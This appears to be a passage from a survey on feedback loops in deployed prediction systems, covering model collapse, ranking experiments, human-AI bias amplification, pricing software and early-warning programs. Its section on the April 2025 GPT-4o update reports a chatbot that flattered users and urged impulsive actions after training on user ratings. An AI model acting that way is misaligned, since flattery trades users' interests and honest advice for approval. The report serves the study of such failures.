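A simple example of late collapse is a chain of models in which each fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous model's curve. The standard fit (maximum likelihood) is slightly too narrow on average, because it measures spread around the sample's own average. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1 percent per round, leaving about 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. The chain approaches an unintended attracting fixed point, a curve with no spread, which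 corresponds to a model that always gives the same output.

Both examples depend on sampling. Hardt points out that with unlimited data, a model that retrains only on its own output doesn't change. Every model is then a fixed point, and none is attracting. With limited data, each round adds a random error, and there is no real text to correct it.

### Replacing data or keeping it

The outcome changes if each model also trains on all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained a small language model on it, had the model write a new collection of the same size, and then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together.

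The error on held-out original stories rose from one model to the next when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This was true of all four models tested, which had between 9 million and 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means only data from outside the chain.

A recursion for a single number explains the difference. Suppose each model estimates an average, such as the mean length of a story, and let mₙ be the nth model's estimate. Each batch of data has an average that differs from the true average of its source by a random error eₙ, with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, then

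mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors add up, and after n rounds their total variance is nv. Now suppose the developers keep every batch. The first n − 1 batches have an average of mₙ₋₁, because that is what the previous model learned from them. The new batch has an average of mₙ₋₁ + eₙ and makes up only 1/n of the data, so

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The variance is now v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), which never exceeds vπ²/6, or about 1.64v.

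The second approach also gives later models more data, which could explain the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tested a third approach, in which developers discard the old data but have each model write a larger batch, so that the total is the same as if they had kept everything. In the recursion, the nth round then adds an error with variance v/n. The table gives the total error variance as a multiple of v:

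| Models so far | Replace | Replace with larger batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Larger batches slow the growth but don't stop it, and in the story experiment they only slowed the decline. For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the result in the last column and credit the result in the first column to earlier work by Dohmatob and others. In both results, v equals σ²d/(T − d − 1), where d is the number of input variables, T is the number of records per round and σ² is the noise variance.

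Keeping all the data makes the estimate settle, but not necessarily at the true value. Errors from early rounds stay in the data, and where the estimate settles depends on chance, as it did for the patrol shares in the urn model when both districts had the same crime rate.

Accumulating data does not help every model equally. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse severely.

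### Adding fresh real data

In these experiments, no new real data arrived after the first round. Hardt analyses what happens when some does. Let P* be the distribution of real text and Pₜ the distribution that the model has learned by round t. Each new training set contains a fraction λ of text from the latest model and a fraction 1 − λ of fresh real text, with no older data. With unlimited data in each round,

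Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

If 90 percent of the training text comes from the model, each round still closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model's output and real text, so less than a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds. Real text is now an attracting fixed point, presumably one the developers want.

Hardt proves that the model converges to real text even if the share of real text shrinks toward zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, so it shrinks toward zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the original gap remains after any number of rounds.

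Keeping old data makes this correction much slower. If developers add the same amount of text each round, a tenth of it real, and discard nothing, the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. If the starting pool is the size of one round's addition, closing nine tenths of the gap takes more than 10 billion rounds, compared with 22 when developers discard old data.

This is compatible with the advice to keep everything, because the two analyses concern different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data and studies how fast the effect of a bad start fades. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start from real data and study how sampling errors build up. If sampling error is added to Hardt's recursion for the single-number example, with 10 percent real text and no old data, the error variance settles at v/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3v, which is more than three times the limit for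 keeping everything. Developers who start from good data therefore have more reason to keep it than those who start from a flawed model's output.

### Is collapse inevitable?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that collapse generally persists when models train on a mix of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. According to *Context Collapse*, a synthetic share as small as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

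Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* counts any data from a distribution that differs from the real one as synthetic. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset comes from a source whose average is too high by 1. The combined average is too high by 0.01, no matter how much of the same mixture developers collect. In Hardt's loop, the source of the synthetic data improves every round, so this bias shrinks.

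Researchers also define "collapse" differently. Some would apply the word to an error that levels off at 1.64v, which is 64 percent higher than that of a model trained once on the original data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve it for errors that keep growing. *Position* (2025) argues that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse, and notes that the real share also falls toward zero when data accumulate. The recursions support this more optimistic view of whether a chain of models will degrade without limit, but they don't show that synthetic data are harmless.

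Some newer systems are designed to generate and select their own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of performative prediction. One of the paper's experiments uses a router, a program that selects which language model should answer a question. The router's selections determine which answers developers see, and therefore what data the router is trained on next.

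Their work shows how easily people can be overconfident about where such a loop will settle. Errors from earlier rounds carry over into each new round, but a standard confidence interval accounts only for the sampling error in the latest data. Suppose 0.8 of the previous error carries over each round and a new error with variance v is added. The total variance approaches v/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8v, so a standard 95 percent interval would contain the stable point only about 76 percent of the time. An engineer who relied on such intervals could mistake sampling error from earlier rounds for a real change in the stable point.

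## Evidence from people and from systems in use

A feedback loop has three links. The system's output changes what people do, their behaviour changes the records, and the records change the next model. Researchers would have to follow all three links until the loop stopped changing, then disturb it and check whether it returned to the same state, to observe an unintended stable equilibrium directly. With real people this takes thousands of participants or years of records, so most studies measure one or two links and infer the rest.

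### Rankings and popularity

In the video app's loop, the same video could end up as a hit or a flop. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether something similar happens with real people by running the same market several times at once. Visitors to their website, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then choose whether to download it.

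The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In one group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called worlds, people also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with a total of 14,341 participants, an average of about 800 per group. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The second run therefore included a very simple recommender that counted downloads and re-sorted the list.

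In both runs, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads in each of the eight worlds than in the group without download counts, and the effect was stronger in the second run. Different worlds also had different hits. Averaged over every pair of worlds, the difference in a song's share of downloads was larger than the difference between random halves of the group without counts, and it was larger again in the second run. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

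The worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and random samples of the same population, so the extra differences between them must come from early chance events that later visitors' reactions amplified. This is direct evidence that the same feedback loop, run with real people, can lead to different outcomes.

It is less clear that these resting points are attracting. Salganik and colleagues say they needed so many participants for the worlds to reach "reasonably steady states". But a list that uses total downloads changes more slowly over time, as the urn model of police patrols did, even if its resting point isn't attracting. Testing this would require disturbing a settled world, for example by swapping the download counts of two songs, and seeing whether the old order returned. The 2006 experiment didn't include such a test.

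It also didn't isolate the effect of position, because the second run changed both the order of the songs and the layout of the page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured that effect for search engines. They wrote a browser extension that 85 volunteers used for five months from September 2023. For each search on Google or Bing, the extension chose an arrangement at random and rearranged the page in about 40 milliseconds, before the person saw it. It recorded the position of the clicked result but not the search terms. The volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google. The analysis used 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably.

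Google's first result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place, 24 percent one place lower, and about 16 percent two places lower. Moving the second result down one place reduced its clicks by 39 percent. Ads and shopping boxes added to the effect. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, showing the box and ads and moving the first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66 percent. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for a similar combination of moving rival shopping services down and giving Google's own service a prominent box.

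In every arrangement tested, the result at the top got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, at least for a search engine that doesn't personalize its results. If an engine re-sorted results by their average number of clicks, it would keep whichever one it had put first. Yet the clicks did reflect quality to some extent, because Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did in the same place. An engine that never changed the order would not have the data to make this comparison. (Real engines are unlikely to sort by raw clicks, since there is a large literature on correcting click data for the effect of position.)

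The experiment measured only the first link, from output to behaviour. No ranking was retrained on the altered clicks, so the claim about stability is an inference about what retraining would do. The researchers had approached the volunteers personally or by email, so the volunteers may not be typical. Each change lasted for a single search, and the analysis assumes that it didn't affect the person's later searches. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to a permanent change. If the top result were poor every day, people might come to trust that position less and click on it less often.

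### People who learn from a machine

A ranking can change what people click without changing their opinions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether an AI system can also change how people judge things for themselves. In the first experiment, 50 people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each person did this 100 times, and "more sad" was correct exactly half the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people first did the task alone, then each did it 300 more times, seeing the network's answer after giving their own each time.

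| Who judged | Share of answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% |
| Network trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, working alone | 49.9% |
| New group, first block with the network | 50.7% |
| New group, last block with the network | 61.4% |

The figures for the new group include only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer to the same faces, so the rise reflects a change in their own judgement rather than copying.

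The network was more biased than the people it learned from because their answers were noisy, with only 63 percent correct. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with an extreme case, training the network on random answers of which 53 percent were "more sad". The pictures then gave no help in predicting the answers, so the network could make the fewest errors by always answering "more sad", which it did. When they instead trained it on correct answers, with 3 percent switched to create the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A learner that minimizes its errors can therefore turn a slight imbalance into a large one if it can't tell the cases apart.

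When people took the place of the network, the bias did not grow. The last group said "more sad" 50.6 percent of the time before seeing other people's answers and 51.5 percent while seeing them, a difference that could easily be chance. People's beliefs about their partner also mattered. They changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network but in only 11 percent of disagreements with another person. When they wrongly believed that the other person was an AI system, they changed it in 32 percent.

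This experiment covers all three links but goes around the loop only once. That pass roughly doubled the bias, from 3.1 percentage points in the first group to an average of 6.3 in the new group while it worked with the network. If later passes also doubled small biases, unbiased judgement would be a repelling fixed point, and any slight bias would grow until something stopped it. But the researchers did not train a second network on the new group's answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would keep growing from one pass to the next. The new group's bias was still rising in the last block. People working alone, however, tended to correct themselves. The first group said "more sad" 56.7 percent of the time in the first quarter of the task and 51.9 percent after that. A loop that included this correction might settle at a moderate bias.

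The influence was weaker in a second task, where 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. One algorithm overestimated the figure by 25 points on average. People who worked with it went from overestimating by 0.6 points to 2.7 points, a rise equal to about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up with more practice, another 50 people reached a bias of 5 points. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so such influence can also improve judgement. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

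Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the images showed White men. In the United States, only 44 percent of financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32 percent of the time at first, and more often after seeing the generated images. A control group that saw pictures of fractals showed no such increase. The experiment tested only how a system's output affects people's judgements, not whether those judgements affect the images used to train later generators.

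### A chatbot that learned from its users

People can also influence the machine. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

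The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted on a blog by Willison (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they weakened the main reward signal. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

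According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, OpenAI's pre-release offline evaluations of the update did not detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the new version. The second use resembles the outer loop in the simulated news site.

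The episode is valuable because it shows the link from records to the next model in a widely used product, while most field studies cover only what happens after a model is in use. It also supports the earlier experiments in which a chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings learned to please them at their expense. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The system also didn't reach an equilibrium. OpenAI stepped in after three days, before it could train another model on ratings of the flattering one.

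Whether such a loop would settle on flattery without intervention depends on how flattery affects people's ratings of a chatbot. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes research by Cheng and others, published in *Science* in 2026. They found that sycophantic answers were common across leading chatbots and could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The same answers increased people's trust in the chatbot and their preference for it, so flattering answers are likely to get higher ratings.

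But the users who complained in April 2025 were also giving feedback, and their complaints pushed against flattery. A chatbot trained on ratings might therefore settle at a level of flattery that people enjoy and don't notice. This conjecture is hard to test because people who don't notice the flattery won't reveal it by complaining.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

OpenAI's episode ended within days, but records from German petrol stations cover three years. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can compare prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to study whether real sellers that use pricing software end up with high prices, as simulated ones often do. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Vendors say that their programs learn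 from past prices, sales and costs, and that most stations let them run without intervening.

Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's four authors, explain how they did this. They looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
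- how quickly it reacts when a rival changes its price
- how strongly its price responds to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responds to local weather

For each measure of a station's behaviour, a statistical test picked the week in which it changed most sharply. A single change could have many causes, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software went on sale.

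A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead. A station might buy the software when it gets a better manager, for example, and its higher profits might be due to the manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidize the software for all its stations, for reasons that should have little to do with any one station's manager. Using only these predicted differences in adoption, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15 percent.

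If the software caused the rise, it may have done so by predicting demand better rather than by weakening competition. In that case, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rivals. The researchers therefore compared markets with different numbers of stations and found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put the rise in those markets at almost 40 percent.

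An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives more detail on the smallest markets, treating each postcode area as a market:

| Stations in the market | Which stations adopt | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

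Prices rose only when two programs competed with each other, as one would expect if the increase comes from feedback between them. One program facing a human rival made no difference (second row), which is evidence against the idea that software raises prices wherever someone installs it.

The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits the long training times in the simulations. After both had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. This looks more like a threat than the simulated sellers' behaviour did, since many of them also cut their price when a rival raised its own. However, an ordinary competitor might also match a price cut quickly to avoid losing customers, so the pattern doesn't establish that the cuts were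 threats.

The estimates have changed between versions. The draft used three kinds of behaviour instead of four, counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters and found an average rise in margins of 9 percent. A description of a talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), puts the rise at 30 percent in markets where all stations adopt. Every version reports a rise, but its size is uncertain. It also isn't known which program each station ran. If neighbouring stations bought theirs from the same vendor, that vendor's software could use data from all of them to coordinate their prices, without any program learning to do so by trial and error.

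The study documents the link from prices to rivals' behaviour. The year's delay suggests that the programs were learning from the results, but the study does not show this learning directly. It also does not establish that the markets settled into a stable state. The draft's records end in December 2018, about a year and a half after most stations adopted the programs. If margins began to rise after a year, the records cover only about six months in which they could have levelled off.

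### When people barely respond

A feedback loop requires people to respond to the system's output, and sometimes they barely respond. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a program that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil and their surroundings. It sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first but did not require it. The high-risk label was meant to be self-negating, because pupils who received it would get help to finish on time.

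Farina and Perdomo cite these schools as having a jump in graduation at the cutoff. In the original study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues are much less certain that there was one.

The program labelled pupils as high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5 percent, as moderate risk up to about 81.5 percent, and as low risk above that. Pupils just above and just below a cutoff are almost alike except for their label, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. (Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.) Perdomo and colleagues made the comparison in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year:

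| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no jump. The labels may still have helped, and an effect of five points would be worth having.

Even a jump of 4.8 points would cause only a small oscillation. Suppose the predictions are accurate and a pupil would have a 73 percent chance of graduating without the high-risk label. A prediction of 73 percent triggers the label, which raises the chance to 77.8 percent. A model refitted to such outcomes would predict 77.8 percent, so the label would be removed and the chance would fall back to 73 percent. The prediction would alternate endlessly, as in the clinic example, but with a swing of about five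 points instead of sixty. This would affect only pupils whose chance without the label is between 70.7 and 75.5 percent, because a correct prediction exists for everyone else.

The Wisconsin program consistently predicted lower graduation rates than pupils went on to achieve. Most of this gap is probably prediction error, although a very successful self-negating prediction would produce the same pattern. Among White pupils with a score of around 35 percent, for example, about 80 percent graduated, a difference of 45 points. The estimated effect of a high-risk label is about five points, and the top of its interval is below 12. Those estimates apply to pupils near the cutoffs, so they don't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

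Randomized trials of similar programs are consistent with this. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. About half the schools, chosen at random, introduced an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in those schools than in the others, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades. Results were similar in a two-year trial with 41 schools. Both trials were short compared with the time a pupil takes to graduate, and schools in the first had trouble implementing the system.

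The response may have been weak because a warning doesn't give a school the means to help. It may also have been weak because dropping out depends heavily on where pupils go to school. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and once Perdomo and colleagues had included the characteristics of a pupil's school and district, adding facts about the individual pupil improved the predictions only slightly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so it is hard to say more.

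The loop was also extremely slow. The state trained new models every year, but only on pupils whose graduation results were already known. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, learned from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14. If the state always used a five-year window with the same delay, the 2018–19 model was the first that could have learned from pupils with scores, and they made up only one of its five year groups. The eighth-graders that model scored were due to graduate in 2023, the year the program ended.

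## How to detect a feedback loop that has settled

Engineers usually monitor a deployed model by checking whether its error is rising and whether the incoming data are changing. Neither happens once a feedback loop has settled. If the video app predicts that nobody will watch a video, and nobody does, the error is zero and each week's log looks like the last. These checks would show the same thing for a model that has no effect on its data.

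### Why the alarms stay silent

Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that drift detectors don't observe drift directly. They infer it from statistics, such as the error rate, that depend on the model they monitor.

A feedback loop can change the data while lowering the error. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) simulated streams of cases in which certain predictions attracted more cases of the same kind. DDM, a common detector that raises an alarm when the error rises, never detected the feedback. ADWIN, which monitors the data themselves, detected all but the weakest feedback. But once a model has brought its data to a stable state, ADWIN can't detect the feedback either, because the data have stopped changing. Gower-Winter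 and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers must catch such drift before the loop settles.

Alarms can fail even earlier if the model adapts quickly. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) paired a constantly updating model with a monitor that adds up excess errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. At one common threshold, the monitor missed 8 percent of changes that raised the error rate by 33 points, but 96 percent of those that raised it by 50 points, because the model corrected the larger errors before the total reached the threshold. Feedback did not cause these changes, but a company that retrains quickly could erase the signs of a loop in the same way.

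Good accuracy after deployment does not show that a model is harmless. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with two groups of patients, in which a model is used to reserve treatment for patients with good predictions. They show that if the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, the model distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones at least as well after deployment as before. The radiotherapy centre's improved accuracy was therefore to be expected, even though more patients died.

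Engineers who suspect a feedback loop can refit the model to current data and see whether it changes. If it doesn't, the model is stable, but a better state may still exist. Current data can't be used to measure the loss another model would have after its own deployment, which is the quantity Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify as missing. A model with no influence on its environment would also pass this check, and an influential one could fail it just because the world had changed for other reasons.

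### Comparing successive models

If the engineers kept their models from before the loop settled, they can estimate the strength of the feedback with Hardt's two-round calculation, which divides each change in the model by the one before it. For the biased coin, the sequence 0, 0.2, 0.24 has changes of 0.2 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, which is the true effect of the forecast.

If the strength of the feedback varies between items, engineers can calculate the ratio of successive changes in the prediction for each item. For the two videos of equal quality, the predictions began 0, 1, 1.5 and 0, 1, 1.8, so the ratios are 0.5 and 0.8. After two rounds, engineers could have known that placement would inflate the second video's prediction more than the first's.

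At the stable point, every change is zero, so the ratio of successive changes is 0/0. Sampling error makes the ratio useless well before that. The coin's next two changes are 0.008 and 0.0016. With 10,000 tosses per round, each estimate of θ has a standard error of about 0.004, which is half the first change and more than twice the second.

The ratio also misleads if the environment drifts for other reasons. Suppose the forecast had no effect, but the mark's own effect rose from 0.2 in one round to 0.24 in the next. Retraining would again give 0, 0.2 and 0.24, and the ratio would again be 0.2. If the mark's effect rose by the same amount every round, the ratio would approach 1 for any feedback strength between −1 and 1, so a steady trend would look like nearly runaway feedback.

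### Adding noise to the predictions

Engineers have to disturb a settled loop to learn anything new from it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. If the next round's predictions are higher for items that received positive numbers, the earlier predictions must have caused the difference, since nothing else in the system is related to the random numbers. Engineers can use this method without knowing how the feedback travels, which helps in companies where many models feed into each other.

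Let ν be the noise added to an item's prediction, and y′ the model's next prediction for that item. If the feedback is linear, its estimated strength is

covariance of y′ and ν / variance of ν

With n items, the standard error of the estimated feedback strength is about s/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the standard deviation of the part of y′ that the current prediction doesn't explain. If n is 100,000, s is 0.5 and σ is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.03, so noise a tenth as large as the unexplained variation would be enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.1.

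Wager and colleagues tried the method on a search-engine classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They created artificial feedback by altering historical logs according to about six rules. The method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, including a jump whose location they had specified in advance.

Noise can't reveal an effect that is the same for every prediction. If using the model at all raised every later prediction by 1, predictions would rise equally for items with positive noise and items with negative noise. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), which describes the same method, also assumes that feedback depends only on the latest prediction.

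### Holdout groups and random predictions

A holdout group can measure the constant effect that noise misses. Engineers choose some people at random and make sure nobody acts on the model's predictions about them. At the radiotherapy centre, this could mean treating a random sample of patients with fast tumours, as the centre did before it had the model. In the invented example, 50 percent of them would survive, compared with 30 percent of the untreated patients. This difference would show that the predictions were changing outcomes and that the old policy was better for these patients.

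A holdout group still lives in an environment that the system shapes. Drivers who don't see a navigation app's forecasts still get stuck in traffic caused by drivers who do. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't always show what would happen if nobody used the system.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, suggest testing whether predictions influence outcomes before building a model. Researchers toss a coin to set each case's prediction to 0 or 1, people act on it, and the researchers compare the outcomes. The predictions are random because a doctor's own predictions already reflect the patient's condition. If patients whom doctors expect to die do die more often, the doctors may have predicted accurately without influencing the outcome.

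Let a and b be the chances of the outcome after a prediction of 0 and 1. At the usual 5 percent significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. A rise from 50 to 60 percent requires about 190 cases per group, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent requires about 19,200. At this size, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would detect it about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. For an effect as large as the one estimated for Wisconsin's high-risk label, from 73 to 77.8 percent, that means about 1,260 pupils per group.

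Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. The test also assumes the effect is the same for everyone, so it would miss a prediction that helped some patients and harmed an equal number of others. And it requires giving people arbitrary predictions, which is easier to justify for films than for palliative care.

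### Cutoffs and old records

Engineers who can't randomize may find useful variation in existing records if they include the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe fitting a model of the outcome with the prediction as an additional input. Whether this works depends on how the old system made its predictions.

Suppose a lender's score is always a tenth of an applicant's income, and repayment depends linearly on both income and score. Applicants with the same income have the same score, so the lender cannot separate the two effects, however much data it collects. It could separate them if it had randomized the scores, reported only a few grades, or used a score that depended on income in a more complicated way than repayment does.

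Grades also create cutoffs, which allow comparisons like the one in Wisconsin. These comparisons still work after a loop has settled if people keep arriving on both sides of the cutoff. But they measure only the effect of predictions on outcomes for people near the cutoff.

### Separating the loop from other drift

Before a loop settles, an ordinary drift detector may notice that the data are moving, but it can't tell whether the model is moving them. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a detector for this purpose, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It works in three stages:

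1. The detector divides cases into bands by one feature, such as income, and predicts 1 in one band and 0 in the next, regardless of what the real model would predict. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the predictions, and it keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
2. It measures how the mix of cases changes between the start and end of each interval.
3. A statistical test compares the changes under the two predictions.

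Suppose a lender alternates between approving applicants from two income bands, and people are more likely to apply for a loan when others with similar incomes are getting them. The share of applicants from the band being approved then rises, and after each switch the rise moves to the other band. A recession could also change who applies, but that change is unlikely to reverse each time the lender switches bands.

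In simulations of self-negating feedback with 100,000 cases per run, the detector found the two strongest levels of feedback in at least 94 percent of runs, a level ten times weaker in 50 percent, and the weakest in 4 percent. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without feedback, although the test was set to allow 1 percent. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. The detector failed completely on credit card data where only 0.17 percent of transactions were fraudulent.

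The detector also worked less well alongside a model that was already pushing the data toward a stable state, and detection fell noticeably when that model handled just a quarter of the cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to real datasets because they knew of no dataset with confirmed performative drift, so it is unclear how the detector would perform on a real platform.

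### How far a platform can move people

Performative power measures how much a company could change people's behaviour through its algorithms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it by listing the actions a platform could take, such as changes to its ranking. For each action, they take the average, over all users, of the distance between a user's data with and without the action. Performative power, P, is the largest of these averages:

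P = largest value over actions f of [average over users u of dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the user's data if nothing changes, and z_f(u) is the same user's data after action f. Investigators choose the data and the distance to suit their question. The data might be how often people click on a rival's products.

An experiment on any single action gives a lower bound on performative power, P. In the search-ranking experiment, moving Google's first result down one place reduced its click rate by 19 percentage points. If the data are the users' chances of clicking on that result, Google's performative power over those volunteers was at least 0.19. Extending this result from single searches to everyone at once requires that one person's clicks don't affect another's.

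P also limits how much engineers could gain by leaving a stable point. If the possible actions include deploying any available model, and the loss meets suitable conditions, a stable model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times P. If P is close to zero, the engineers could stop looking for a model with lower risk. But they would need an upper bound on P to justify stopping, and experiments give lower bounds. If a trial has little effect, the engineers may just have tested the wrong change.

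### Margins of error along the path

As Gao and colleagues showed, a retrained model's margin of error has to allow for errors carried over from earlier rounds. For a model with one parameter, let Vₜ be the variance of its error after t rounds, s the variance due to the latest sample, and g the slope of the retraining map, meaning how far the next model moves for each unit of change in the current one. Then

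Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + s

Engineers can estimate s from the latest data but usually don't know g. Gao and colleagues estimate g by also deploying slightly altered versions of the current model, one for each parameter, and measuring how the resulting data differ. This works even at a stable point, because the altered models supply variation that the loop no longer produces.

The result is a confidence region for the model that retraining would reach after t rounds with unlimited data. Gao and colleagues enlarge this region by Bρᵗ so that it also covers the stable point. Here B is an upper limit on the initial distance from the stable point, and ρ is the contraction factor from the 2020 theorem.

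In tests on a simulated lender whose interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, with g at about 0.57, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the stable point in 96.6 percent of 10,000 runs. Intervals that ignored errors from earlier rounds contained it in 92.1 percent, even with the same enlargement, and intervals based on a single fit contained it in only 4.4 percent. In three settings with weaker feedback, including the language-model router, earlier errors made little difference.

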